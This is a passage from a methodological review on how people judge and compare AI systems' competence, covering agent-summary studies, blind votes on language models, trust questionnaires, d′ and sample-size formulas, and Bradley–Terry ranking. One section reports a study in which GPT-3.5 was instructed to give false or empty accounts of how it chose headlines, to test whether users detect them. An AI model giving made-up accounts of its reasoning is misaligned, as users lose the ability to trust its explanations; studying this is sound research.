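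Only the group that saw critical states was significantly more likely to say they would take control from the worse agent. This group's trust ratings also favoured the better agent, but not significantly. With about 20 people in each group, a study can easily miss a moderate difference in ratings. The questions about taking control had more power to detect a difference because they pooled answers on seven dangerous situations. However, participants only said what they would do and never actually took control.

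Seeing critical states also made people less likely than the other two groups to take control of either agent. So the method raised trust in both agents while helping people distinguish them.

### Showing where two agents disagree

HIGHLIGHTS and critical states both summarise each agent separately. When two agents are fairly good, they may consider the same states important and act the same way in them, which makes their summaries look alike even if they play differently elsewhere. Amir and Amir had suggested that people comparing agents might learn more from states where the agents act differently. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, developed a method for finding them, called DISAGREEMENTS:

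1. One agent, the leader, plays the game. At each step, the program checks what the other agent would do in the same state.
2. If the two agents choose different actions, the second agent takes over for a few steps while the program records what happens.
3. The program returns the game to the point of disagreement, and the leader continues.
4. The program scores each disagreement by how much better one agent's final position is than the other's. It judges a position by adding the two agents' estimates of its value, after putting them on the same scale.
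5. The agents swap roles, and the process starts again.

A video shows the highest-scoring disagreements, with both agents on screen at once and starting from the same position. Viewers see only cases in which the agents act differently, which is the reverse of the same-answer design.

Amitai and Amir tested the method on Frogger, a game in which a frog must cross a busy road and then a river by jumping on floating logs. The best of their three agents averaged about 110,000 points. The second averaged 55,000 and had trouble perceiving oncoming cars, and the third, trained for half as long as the others, averaged 50,000. Seventy-four Mechanical Turk workers chose the better agent in each pair. One group saw HIGHLIGHTS videos and the other saw DISAGREEMENTS videos.

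The HIGHLIGHTS group struggled to identify the better agent, even when it scored twice as high as the other. Participants described the best agent as indecisive, which Amitai and Amir attribute to one clip in which its frog jumped back and forth between logs. The DISAGREEMENTS group did significantly better on all three pairs, including the pair whose scores were only 5,000 points apart.

The two groups also saw different displays. DISAGREEMENTS showed two agents in the same scene at the same time, while HIGHLIGHTS showed them in separate videos. Two frogs are easier to compare when they face the same traffic than when they appear in videos of different moments, so the display might have helped even if the program had picked the moments at random. To find out, researchers would need a third group that watches both agents in the same scene at random moments.

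Participants who saw DISAGREEMENTS were no more confident or satisfied than those who saw HIGHLIGHTS. If Amitai and Amir had asked only how people felt about the summaries, they would have concluded that the two methods were equally good.

Their second experiment shows that a few clips can strongly affect the results. Forty-five workers watched simulated cars on a highway and judged which of two agents showed more of a certain trait, such as keeping its distance from other cars. In one of the two comparisons, participants did significantly better with DISAGREEMENTS than with HIGHLIGHTS, but mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one agent happened to show it only in the bottom lane, where the other agent was rewarded for driving. In the other comparison, some DISAGREEMENTS clips misled participants because one agent happened to have an empty lane ahead. Researchers can reduce this risk by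 making several summaries of each agent and showing different ones to different participants.

These methods also need a fixed list of possible actions to compare, such as left, right, up and down. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) describes this as a limitation of earlier summary methods, because many robots can move by any amount in any direction.

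### Ranking six agents

A buyer who can't afford the best product may need to know which is second best. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?*, asked people to rank six agents from best to worst. They introduced the term "explanation resolution" for the smallest difference between agents that an explanation lets people detect. The term corresponds to Lee and See's resolution of trust, but describes the explanation rather than the user.

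The agents played a larger version of tic-tac-toe, in which a player wins by getting four in a row on a nine-by-four board. Dodge and colleagues trained one neural network and made the other five agents by copying it and adding random noise to one of its layers. This conveniently produces agents that differ in quality but look the same to users. To establish the agents' true ranking, they ran a tournament with 1,000 games between each pair.

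To rank six agents, ten participants watched games between agents they chose and could consult three kinds of chart showing how highly an agent had scored each square at each move. Two ranked all six agents correctly. On average, participants placed 2.9 agents correctly, compared with one expected from guessing. Of the 31 wrong placements, 23 were off by one rank.

Seven participants correctly identified the best agent, and seven identified the worst. Only three correctly placed the third-best agent, and three the fourth-best. These two were hard to separate because they were almost equally strong. The third-best beat the fourth-best by 526 games to 474 in the tournament, so a participant who watched them play once had an almost even chance of seeing the weaker one win. By contrast, the best agent beat the worst by 975 games to 25.

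Participants could have produced much of this ranking by noting which agents won. Dodge and colleagues had no group that watched the games without the charts, so we can't tell from their study how much the charts helped. It was a qualitative study of how people rank agents, and some participants hardly used two of the three charts. One of them relied almost entirely on a single chart, which showed an agent's scores over time, and concluded from it that the best agent misjudged its chances and could have secured a win earlier. Remarks like this are better evidence that a participant learned something from a chart than the ranking is.

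The agents' true ranking also depended on the test. The fourth-best agent beat the fifth by 592 games to 408, but it won 73.0% of games against an opponent that moved at random, while the fifth won 81.4%. Researchers have to tell participants what the agents will be doing, or a reasonable answer can be counted as wrong.

The studies of Pacman, Frogger and tic-tac-toe all asked about skill. People may answer differently when asked which agent they would like to work with. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), participants worked with several AI partners and chose between them two at a time. They preferred partners that were considerate of their actions over partners designed purely to maximise performance. The researchers found evidence that people want to make a meaningful contribution to the team. Asking people which agent they prefer therefore doesn't measure which one they think is more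 competent.

### Blind votes on language models

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a website that ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt and receives two answers side by side from models whose names are hidden. She votes for the better answer or declares a tie, and the site then reveals the names. It combines the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each language model's strength from its wins and losses.

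Hiding the systems' names prevents visitors from voting for a familiar brand. But visitors write their own requests, so there is usually no agreed correct answer to check their votes against, and many requests, such as one for a birthday poem, have no correct answer at all. A vote may reflect an answer's facts, argument, length, layout or friendly tone. Length is especially hard to interpret because the extra text can be useful detail or padding. To test whether voters prefer correct answers, researchers can use questions with known answers and pair plain correct answers with polished wrong ones.

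Preferences about style matter more as models improve. The table below uses invented numbers for two pairs of models that answer factual questions. In both pairs the better model makes half as many errors as the weaker one, and the errors are independent. Voters notice every error, and when both answers are right or both are wrong, they can judge only by style.

| | Models right 80% and 60% of the time | Models right 98% and 96% of the time |
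|---|---|---|
| Questions on which exactly one model is right | 44% | 6% |
| Votes for the better model if style has no effect | 60% | 51% |
| Votes for the better model if style favours the weaker one by 55 to 45 | 57% | 46% |

A slight preference for the weaker model's style has little effect on the result in the first pair but reverses it in the second. Real voters will also miss some errors, especially on questions they could not answer themselves. A public vote can therefore become less informative about correctness as models improve, even if voters are as careful as before. Testers can compensate by choosing harder questions, but then they need voters who can check the answers.

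### Trust in responses seen alone and side by side

Most people use one assistant at a time and don't see what another would have written. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) compared this situation with seeing responses from more than one assistant. They asked 99 people to imagine being news reporters who used AI assistants to write headlines. All the responses came from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, which was given different instructions about explaining its choice.

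Some responses explained the headline before giving it, and others explained it afterwards. In some, the model followed an instruction to invent a completely false account of how it chose the headline. Others began with a placebo explanation, in which the model claimed to have thought deeply but gave no reasons.

Participants first saw the responses one at a time and rated on a five-point scale whether each made sense, whether it was useful and whether they trusted the assistant. They then ranked groups of the same responses by trustworthiness and repeated the procedure with a second article.

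Participants' individual ratings did not differ significantly between types of response on any of the three questions. Most participants somewhat or strongly agreed that they trusted the assistant, regardless of the type of response. When participants ranked the responses, however, nearly all the differences were significant. They ranked responses with genuine explanations above those with false ones, and those with false explanations above those that only claimed the assistant had thought deeply.

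Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may recognise a misleading explanation when they can compare it with others but are poor at catching one on its own. The results could also come from the difference between rating and ranking. A participant who trusts one assistant slightly more than another may rate both 4 out of 5, but in a ranking she has to put one first. Rankings can therefore reveal small differences that a five-point scale misses, but they don't show whether those differences are large enough to affect what people do. Participants also gave their rankings after their ratings, when they had already read every response.

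The rankings also don't isolate the effect of the explanation. Each new instruction could produce a new headline as well as a new explanation, so participants may have ranked some responses higher because they liked the headline. Sharma and colleagues measured how closely the model's headlines matched the ones journalists had written. The scores roughly followed the trust rankings, although most of the differences were not statistically significant. Attaching different explanations to the same headline would solve this problem.

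One model wrote all the AI responses, so the study also could not test whether participants can identify the more competent of two systems. Its main lesson is that researchers should show responses side by side to learn whether people can detect a difference, and one at a time to predict how people will react to an assistant in ordinary use. In the second case, each response should preferably go to a different group, so that nobody sees the alternatives.

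### When people can see the brand

Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction*, compared students' opinions of three models with the models' results. They gave ten undergraduate problems about digital circuits to GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku. Twenty-four students who had taken or were taking a course in the subject chose which two models to compare, and knew which was which. For each problem, they said which answer they preferred and which they thought was correct, and could also answer "both" or "none". Perplexity, another AI system, graded the models' answers against the official solutions.

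No model matched the official solution to any of the first seven problems, yet 68% of the students' judgements on these problems labelled a wrong answer as correct. In the first problem, a circuit with unusual wiring counts 0, 6, 2, 5, 1, 4 and then returns to 0. GPT and Claude described it as an ordinary counter from 0 to 7, and Gemini's answer was a counter from 0 to 5. The models described a familiar textbook circuit instead of the one in the diagram, and their explanations were fluent and consistent with that mistake.

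The figure of 68% probably overstates how badly the students judged. In two of the seven problems, all three models' circuits did the required job but did not connect certain inputs as instructed. The marking gave no partial credit, so a student who thought such a circuit was correct counted as wrong, even though she understood what it did.

Students preferred GPT most often and also named it most often as the correct model. Gemini had the most correct answers, with three out of ten, while GPT and Claude had two each. A difference of one problem is too small to establish that Gemini was more competent, so the study is clearer evidence that students accepted wrong answers than that they picked the wrong system.

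Thota and colleagues let students see the models' names because people choose AI tools partly by familiarity and reputation. But every student saw them, so we can't tell whether GPT's lead came from its brand or from its writing, which students rated as the most consistent and confident. Students also chose which models to compare, so a model they selected more often had more chances to receive votes. Researchers could measure the brand's effect by assigning the pairs themselves and showing the same answers to three groups, one with the correct names, one with no names and one with the names swapped.

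Even that design would show the answer and the explanation together, as the headline study and an ordinary blind vote do. To separate their effects on a circuit problem, researchers could show some students only each model's final counting sequence and show others the sequence with the reasoning. If the second group were better at identifying the model with more correct answers, the reasoning would have helped. If they only accepted more answers from every model, the reasoning would have persuaded them without helping them judge which model was more competent.

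## Scoring the choices between two systems

The simplest score for a pairwise comparison is the percentage of choices that went to the more accurate system. Guessing gives 50% on average. A score well below 50% means that something people were shown led them to choose the weaker system.

Psychologists call this task two-alternative forced choice, since participants see two options and must pick one. They often convert the percentage of correct choices into d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which measures discrimination, here how well participants can tell the better system from the worse one.

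### From percent correct to d′

The conversion assumes that a participant forms an impression of each system's quality and picks the system that seems better. Her impressions vary with the inputs she sees and how closely she looks, so she sometimes picks the weaker system. In the standard model, impressions of each system follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with the same standard deviation for both. The distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, is d′.

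The difference between the two impressions therefore averages d′. When two quantities vary independently, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances, here 1 + 1 = 2, so the standard deviation of the difference is √2. The participant is right whenever the difference is above zero. Working back from how often that happens to the distance between the curves gives:

d′ = √2 × z(proportion correct)

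The function z converts a proportion to the point on a normal curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that has that proportion of the area to its left. Half the area lies to the left of 0, so z(0.5) = 0. Since 70% lies to the left of 0.524, 70% correct gives a d′ of √2 × 0.524 = 0.74. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists the commands for z in common software, such as NORMSINV in Excel.

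| Percent correct | 50 | 60 | 70 | 76 | 80 | 90 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 0 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.81 | 2.33 |

Going from 80% to 90% correct takes a larger improvement in discrimination (0.62) than going from 50% to 60% (0.36). Percentages don't show this because they can't rise above 100.

A perfect score has no finite d′. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* describes a correction for the similar problem in yes-or-no tasks, which adds half a trial to the right answers and half to the wrong ones. With the same correction here, 20 correct choices out of 20 become 20.5 out of 21, which gives a d′ of 2.80.

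Researchers should also state which formula they used for d′. Landy gives the forced-choice task a separate d′ that is √2 times larger, which would turn 0.74 into 1.05. The √2 is meant to make the result comparable with d′ from tasks in which people accept or reject one answer at a time. But Langley (2006), in *d' is not appropriate for contrasting yes-no and forced-choice recognition*, notes that the predicted relation sometimes fails when people have to tell two kinds of thing apart rather than detect a signal.

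### Position bias, "no preference" and confidence

A forced choice prevents participants from approving of everything, but they can still favour one side of the screen. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that percent correct is free of response bias only if people favour neither alternative in advance.

Showing the better system equally often on each side stops a bias toward one side from inflating the score, but the bias still makes people seem less able than they are. Suppose participants are right 85% of the time when the better system is on the left and 45% of the time when it is on the right. Their average is 65%, which gives a d′ of 0.54. Averaging the two z values (1.04 and −0.13) before multiplying by √2 gives 0.64, the d′ of people who favour neither side and are right 68% of the time. Researchers should therefore record which side the better system was on as well as which system each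 participant chose.

A "no preference" option makes the success rate ambiguous. If 50 of 100 participants choose correctly, 30 choose wrongly and 20 abstain, the success rate is 62.5% without the abstentions, 60% if each counts as half right, and 50% if each counts as wrong. Counting them as half right is the most natural, since those participants would have averaged that score by guessing. Making everyone choose is better still, because people who feel they are guessing may still have noticed a difference.

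Confidence weights cause a similar problem. On the scale that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used, which runs from −1 to 1 and counts an unconfident choice half as much as a confident one, three very different (invented) results all produce an average of 0.20:

- 60% of choices are right, and everyone is confident.
- 70% of choices are right, and nobody is confident.
- 20% of choices are right and confident, and everyone else has no preference.

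The average can be negative when most choices are right. If 60% are right but unconfident and 40% are wrong but confident, the average is −0.10. Researchers can avoid this by scoring only correctness and separately checking whether confident choices were right more often.

### How many choices a study needs

Suppose people can pick the better system 60% of the time. To show that this is better than guessing, researchers need enough choices to make a lucky run of guesses unlikely. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of announcing an effect in either direction when there is none, and want an 80% chance of finding a real one. This takes about 194 independent choices:

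n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194

With 194 choices, guessing would produce more than 57% correct, or less than 43%, about one time in twenty. If the true rate is 60%, the study has an 80% chance of observing more than 57% correct. To have the same chance of detecting a difference from guessing, a study needs about 47 choices if the true rate is 70% and about 783 if it is 55%.

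These figures assume that each choice is independent of the others, which is seldom true when participants make several choices each. Some people know the subject better, and some like one system's style and pick it every time. The intraclass correlation measures how alike one person's choices are. It is 0 if her choices resemble each other no more than they resemble other people's, and 1 if she is either always right or always wrong. The design effect then shows how many times more choices the study needs:

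design effect = 1 + (choices per person − 1) × intraclass correlation

With 20 choices per person and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The study therefore needs about 563 choices from 29 people instead of 194 choices from ten. Stopping at 194 would give only as much information as 67 independent choices.

Asking each person more questions soon stops helping, because one person's choices tend to be correlated. If the correlation is 0.1, 20 choices from one person give about as much information as seven independent choices, and adding more can never give as much information as more than ten. The correlation may be much higher if the person sees the same two systems every time, because a single reaction to their style can decide every choice.

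### Why one pair of systems is a sample of one

The same reasoning applies to the systems. An experiment with one pair, such as the heat-map comparison of VGG-16 and AlexNet, has a sample of one pair, however many people take part. It can show that people prefer VGG-16's heat maps to AlexNet's, but not that heat maps generally help people find the more accurate network.

Psychologists have long faced this problem with the words, faces and photographs they show participants. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, a 2012 article, notes that researchers seldom account for the sampling of such materials in their analysis, despite numerous warnings. Wolsiefer explains that if the analysis of an implicit attitude test ignores variation between stimuli, the results generalise only to other participants who see exactly the same stimuli.

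Suppose that people pick the better system 60% of the time on average across all pairs of systems, and that the rates for individual pairs have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The table shows the typical error researchers would make when estimating this average with different designs, assuming independent choices.

| Design | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 194 choices, one pair | 10.6 |
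| 1,940 choices, one pair | 10.1 |
| 194 choices spread over ten pairs | 4.7 |
| 1,940 choices spread over ten pairs | 3.3 |

Collecting ten times as many choices on one pair of systems barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 194 choices over ten pairs cuts it by more than half. Even a test that only counts how many pairs came out above 50% needs at least six pairs to reach significance at the 5% level. If explanations had no effect, five pairs would all fall on the same side of 50% about 6% of the time, and six pairs about 3% of the time.

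Pairs that share a system are not fully independent. Five systems make ten pairs, and a system that happens to produce unusually attractive pictures affects all four pairs it appears in.

### Analysing participants, items and pairs together

A mixed-effects model can take all these sources of variation into account at once. In such a model, participants, items (the claims, documents or photographs on display) and pairs of systems are random effects, which means that the researcher treats them as samples from larger populations and wants to generalise to those populations. For choices between systems, the model could be:

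log-odds of a correct choice = constant + effect of the accuracy gap + effect of the explanations + participant + item + pair

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong. The last three terms raise the log-odds for able participants, easy items and easy pairs, and lower them for the others. The model should also let the effect of the explanations differ between participants and between pairs. Otherwise, one pair on which the explanations work very well can make the explanations look useful in general.

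Some researchers instead run two separate analyses, one that averages over items and one that averages over participants. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* says this is better than ignoring the items, but warns that it doesn't keep false positives at the intended rate.

Dinu and colleagues analysed their Airbnb experiment using a statistical model with terms for persons and items, like those test designers use to separate pupils' ability from the difficulty of exam questions. Their cautious estimate for the standard deviation of the item terms was 0.59. An item easier by that amount raises a success rate of 50% to 64%, which is more than most explanation methods achieved. They could not separate the effects of the model pairs in the same way, because each explanation method had only one pair for each set of features.

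The 194-choice formula doesn't cover designs that sample both people and items. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) recommends at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, such as 40 participants who each see 40 stimuli. Choices between systems are a different kind of data, so researchers should not just copy this number. They can simulate their own experiment many times with plausible amounts of variation and count how often the analysis finds the effect.

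### Plotting success against the accuracy gap

When the accuracy gap between the two systems varies across pairs, researchers can plot the success rate against the gap. Perception researchers call a plot of performance against signal strength a psychometric curve. With two alternatives, the curve starts at 50%, where there is no difference to detect, and rises towards 100%. A common threshold is the point where d′ reaches 1, at about 76% correct.

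The invented figures below are for two groups of participants, one that saw only the systems' answers and one that also saw the explanations. In both groups, d′ grows in proportion to the gap.

| Accuracy gap | Answers only | Answers and explanations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 52% | 54% | 2 |
| 5 points | 55% | 60% | 5 |
| 10 points | 60% | 69% | 9 |
| 20 points | 69% | 84% | 15 |
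| 30 points | 77% | 93% | 16 |
| 60 points | 93% | 100% | 7 |

The benefit of the explanations seems to range from 2 to 16 points, depending on the gap between the systems, so the thresholds summarize it more consistently. People reach a d′ of 1 at a gap of about 29 points without explanations and about 14 points with them, so the explanations roughly halve the smallest difference people can reliably detect. This is one way to measure what Dodge and colleagues call explanation resolution.

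Lining up real results in the same way shows why the design has to be planned for it. The six conditions with genuine explanations in the experiment by Dinu and colleagues had the following gaps between the two models' accuracy scores:

| Gap in test score | Explanation method and features | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | ridge, 19 | 55.1% |
| 0.011 | lasso, 19 | 54.1% |
| 0.142 | ridge, 27 | 46.7% |
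| 0.148 | lasso, 27 | 54.3% |
| 0.197 | SHAP, 19 | 52.6% |
| 0.361 | SHAP, 27 | 69.5% |

Success stays near chance until the largest gap. That could mean that people notice only very large differences, or that SHAP's charts work well with 27 features. These data can't show which, because the method changes along with the gap. To measure how success varies with the gap, researchers need to test each method at every gap.

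Models with different kinds of fault, such as reliance on irrelevant words and training that stopped too early, also need separate curves.

### What subtracting a control group isolates

In the table of invented results, people who saw only the answers were right more than half the time. Subtracting their success rate from that of the group who also saw explanations shows how much the explanations added to what people could tell from the answers, but not how much the explanations would help on their own. An explanation may contain good evidence of competence and still add nothing if the answers already provide the same evidence.

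The difference also includes any effect of having an explanation at all, such as making people spend longer on each question. Subtracting the success rate of a group given placebo explanations removes most of this effect and leaves the effect of the content, provided the placebos look like real explanations.

For either subtraction, both groups must see the same systems, items and answers. The Airbnb experiment could not fully meet this condition because one control group was the baseline for methods that explained different pairs of models.

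Comparing two groups also takes more data than comparing one group with 50%. To distinguish a success rate of 70% from one of 60%, with the same 5% significance level and 80% power as before, researchers need about 356 independent choices in each group, before allowing for any design effect.

### Ranking more than two systems

With several systems, researchers can use the Bradley–Terry model, as Chatbot Arena does. It gives each system a positive number called its strength. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, set out, the probability that people choose system i over system j is:

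P(i over j) = strength of i / (strength of i + strength of j)

Suppose that participants choose A over B in 60 of 90 comparisons, B over C in 60 of 90, and A over C in 72 of 90. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these results exactly, since 4/(4 + 2) and 2/(2 + 1) both equal 60/90, and 4/(4 + 1) equals 72/90. If a fourth system, D, is compared only with C and wins 30 of 90 comparisons, its strength is 0.5. The model then predicts that people would choose A over D 89% of the time, although nobody has compared the two. This works only if a chain of comparisons links all the systems.

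Strengths are only relative. Multiplying all of them by ten would change none of the predictions, so the strengths don't show whether people think any of the systems is good.

The model also assumes that the systems have a consistent order. If people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 60% of the time, the best fit gives all three the same strength and predicts 50% for every pair. Such a cycle could arise if people judge different pairs by different features, such as length in one and tone in another. Fang and colleagues note that the usual analysis also assumes that pairs are selected independently of the systems' strengths. Letting participants decide which systems to compare, as in the study of digital circuits, can break that assumption.

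Bradley–Terry is a form of logistic regression, so researchers can add a term for position, much as sports analysts add one for playing at home. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes counting a tie as half a win for each system, as well as two older models that treat a tie as a third outcome. In both models, ties become more likely as two systems get closer in strength, so a large number of ties is evidence that people can't tell the systems apart.

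A ranking can look more certain than it is. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes in the Chatbot Arena data could change which model came first. The researchers chose the votes with the most influence, so removing the same number at random would rarely matter. But the result shows that the top models were close, so a ranking should include a margin of error for each system.

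The final step is to compare people's ranking with the order of the systems' measured accuracy. Kendall's tau, a measure of rank correlation, does this by counting pairs:

tau = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Six systems make 15 pairs. If people swap only the third- and fourth-best, 14 pairs are in the right order and one is not, so Kendall's tau is (14 − 1)/15, or 0.87. Tau would be the same if they had swapped only the best and second-best, and it doesn't reflect how far apart the swapped systems were, so researchers should show the accuracy figures next to it.

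The number of systems limits what a rank correlation can show. A random ordering matches the correct ranking one time in six with three systems, one in 24 with four, and one in 120 with five. Adding participants makes the group's ranking more precise, but a perfect match on three systems is still weak evidence that people could rank other systems correctly.

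## Comparing users' trust with each system's accuracy

Researchers can ask users to rate their trust in each system separately, then compare the ratings with that system's measured accuracy. This can show that someone trusts every system too much, which a forced choice between systems cannot. Different groups can also rate different systems, so nobody has to see two side by side.

Researchers can ask people how far they trust the system, how often they think it is right, or where they expect it to fail.

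### Trust questionnaires

The trust questionnaire that AI researchers use most often is a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Respondents rate statements such as "The system is deceptive" from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). A shorter scale has three items: "I could trust the AI tool", "I was confident in the AI tool" and "The AI tool was reliable". *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a study of how people judge whether AI answers are true, used this scale for the answers and again for the supporting information shown with them. Asking about both lets researchers distinguish trust in a system from trust in its explanations.

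Ratings like these are not on the same scale as accuracy. If a system is right 80% of the time, nobody can say whether a well-calibrated user should rate it 5 or 6. A questionnaire can show that people trust the better system more, but not that they trust either system the right amount. Some items also lower a user's trust score for holding an accurate belief. A questionnaire printed in *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025) includes the statement "I can count on it to be correct all the time", which a user should reject if she knows that the system is right 90% of the time. Another item, "I like using the system for decision making", measures whether she likes using the system, not how accurate she thinks it is.

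Researchers also disagree about how good the 12-item scale is. Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, had 1,485 people watch and rate interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. The 12 items worked better as two measures, one of trust and one of distrust, and the ratings did not support combining them into one. Averaging all the items can give the same score to an indifferent user and to one who is both impressed and suspicious. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’*, found that the scale tends to produce favourable ratings. This bias is a bigger problem for judging whether trust is too high than for comparing two systems, since it should affect both systems' ratings in the same way. McGrath and colleagues (2025) tested the scale on a range of AI applications and concluded that it was valid and reliable.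 They also cite a review that counted 30 scales for measuring trust in technology.

The HRI Scale Database is an online catalogue of questionnaires for research on people and robots. In its entry on the 12-item scale (2025), expert reviewers criticise Jian and colleagues for not reporting how they turned a list of words into statements, and say it is unclear whether they ever tested the statements. The database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) gives a newer questionnaire a rating of 62%. That questionnaire's developers defined trust, but according to the reviewers the final items do not capture the definition.

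Even a well-tested scale loses that advantage if researchers drop or reword items, which *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the Trust in Automated* (2025) warns is easy to do. According to *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), many scales written for newer AI also lack consistent validation, such as using separate groups of people to develop and test the scale.

Two studies that both report "trust" may also have measured different things. *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies and found that they defined and measured trust in different ways. It separates cognitive trust, based on evidence of reliability and competence, from affective trust, based on emotional bonds. *Trust Measurement in Human-Technology Interaction* (Akyurt, 2026) sorted 263 items from 63 recent studies into performance, benevolence,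 integrity and overall trust. Researchers interested in competence should report the performance items separately, because a friendly chatbot can score well on benevolence while giving wrong answers.

### Estimates of accuracy and predictions of failure

Asking users to estimate a system's accuracy avoids the problem of units, because the estimate and the true accuracy are on the same scale. Researchers could ask the claims manager, "Out of the next 100 claims like these, how many will the system decide correctly?" They can then subtract the true figure from her answer to see how much she overestimates or underestimates the system.

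To find out whether users know a system's weak points, researchers can ask them to estimate its accuracy separately on typed and handwritten forms, or to rank kinds of task by how well the system does them. They can also ask how likely each answer is to be right. For every such question, researchers need to measure the system's actual performance on the same thing. For example, if users estimate its accuracy on handwritten forms, researchers need enough handwritten forms with known answers to measure it.

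### Level and sensitivity

Suppose two systems are right 90% and 70% of the time, and two buyers estimate their accuracy.

| Buyer | Estimate for A (true value 90%) | Estimate for B (true value 70%) | Mean error | Share of the true gap perceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 85% | 80% | 7.5 points | 25% |
| Eli | 75% | 55% | 15 points | 100% |

The mean error measures calibration, or the level of trust, and counts overestimates and underestimates equally. The last column measures resolution, or sensitivity, as the gap between a buyer's two estimates divided by the true gap of 20 points. Dana's mean error is half of Eli's, but her estimates for the two systems differ by only 5 points, a quarter of the true gap.

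Sensitivity matters more for choosing a system. Suppose every wrong decision costs the company $100, and A costs $10,000 more than B for every 1,000 claims. A makes 100 errors and B makes 300, so A saves $20,000 and is worth the extra price. Dana expects 150 errors from A and 200 from B. That would save only $5,000, less than the extra price, so she buys B. Eli expects far too many errors from both, but he gets the difference right and buys A.

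The level of a user's trust matters more for deciding how much to check the system's work. If a wrong decision costs $100, and a $20 check always catches it, checking saves money only when more than 20% of decisions are wrong. A is wrong 10% of the time, but Eli believes it is wrong 25% of the time, so he has every claim checked. For every 1,000 claims, he spends $20,000 to prevent $10,000 in losses. Dana, who thinks A is wrong 15% of the time, would correctly skip the checks.

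Dana would look better if a study reported only mean error, and the two buyers would look the same if it reported only a correlation. With two systems, anyone who ranks them correctly has a correlation of 1, however small a difference they perceive. With more systems, researchers can plot each person's estimates against the true accuracies and fit a line, whose slope measures sensitivity. They should also calculate each person's error before averaging. If a system is 90% accurate and half the participants estimate 100% while half estimate 80%, the average estimate is exactly right, although everyone is wrong by 10 percentage points.

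### How trust follows stated and observed accuracy

Explanations give people only indirect evidence of accuracy. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tests how direct evidence affects trust. Mechanical Turk workers read about a person at a speed-dating event and predicted whether that person would want to see their date again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their own.

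After 20 events, each worker saw their own score and the model's score, then did 20 more. At the end, workers rated how much they had trusted the model before and after seeing the scores, from 1 ("I didn't trust it at all") to 10 ("I fully trust it"). The researchers also recorded how often workers switched to the model's prediction after first disagreeing with it.

In the first experiment, Yin and colleagues told some of the 1,994 workers that the model's accuracy on earlier data had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, and told the rest nothing about its accuracy. The stated figures were true because the researchers had built four models with those scores. All four made the same predictions for the 40 events, and 80% of those predictions were right. Any difference in trust between the groups therefore came from the stated figure.

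Before workers saw the scores, the model's stated accuracy accounted for 4.9% of the variation in their trust ratings and 6.1% of the variation in how often they switched. After they saw the scores, it accounted for 0.8% and 1.4%. Before seeing the scores, workers told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more than those told 60%, 70% or nothing, but the groups within each set differed little. A bonus of ten cents for each correct prediction made no significant difference.

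The second experiment, with 757 workers, used stated accuracies of 60% and 90%. The stated accuracy still affected trust when the model then got everything right, but the effect was no longer significant when the model got only 55% right.

In the third experiment, 1,042 workers were told that the model's accuracy was 50% or 90%, then saw it get 55%, 80% or 100% of its predictions right in the first half. Everyone saw the same predictions in the second half, so differences in trust during that half reflected what workers had been told and seen earlier. Workers who had seen the model score higher trusted it significantly more, whichever accuracy they had been told.

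People seem to have compared the model with themselves as well as with its advertised accuracy. In the first experiment, workers in all ten groups agreed with the model more often after seeing the scores, even those who had been told it was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%. Only 68 of the 1,994 workers had scored at least as high as the model. A trust rating therefore depends partly on the user's own skill, and two people who agree about a system's accuracy may not trust it equally. Asking users to estimate the system's accuracy as well would show whether they agree.

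Workers also gave both ratings at the end, so seeing the scores may have changed how they remembered their initial trust in the model. The sample of 20 events is small too. A model that is right 80% of the time will get 14 or fewer out of 20 right about one time in five, so a sensible user should not adjust her trust fully to match the score she has seen. Yin and colleagues warn that people may wrongly distrust an accurate model after a poor start.

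*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) extended this work by also showing people the model's confidence in its predictions. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) used familiar analogies to explain a system's stated accuracy. The analogies could help, but people who understood the stated accuracy better did not necessarily use the system better.

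### Ranking the tasks a system does well

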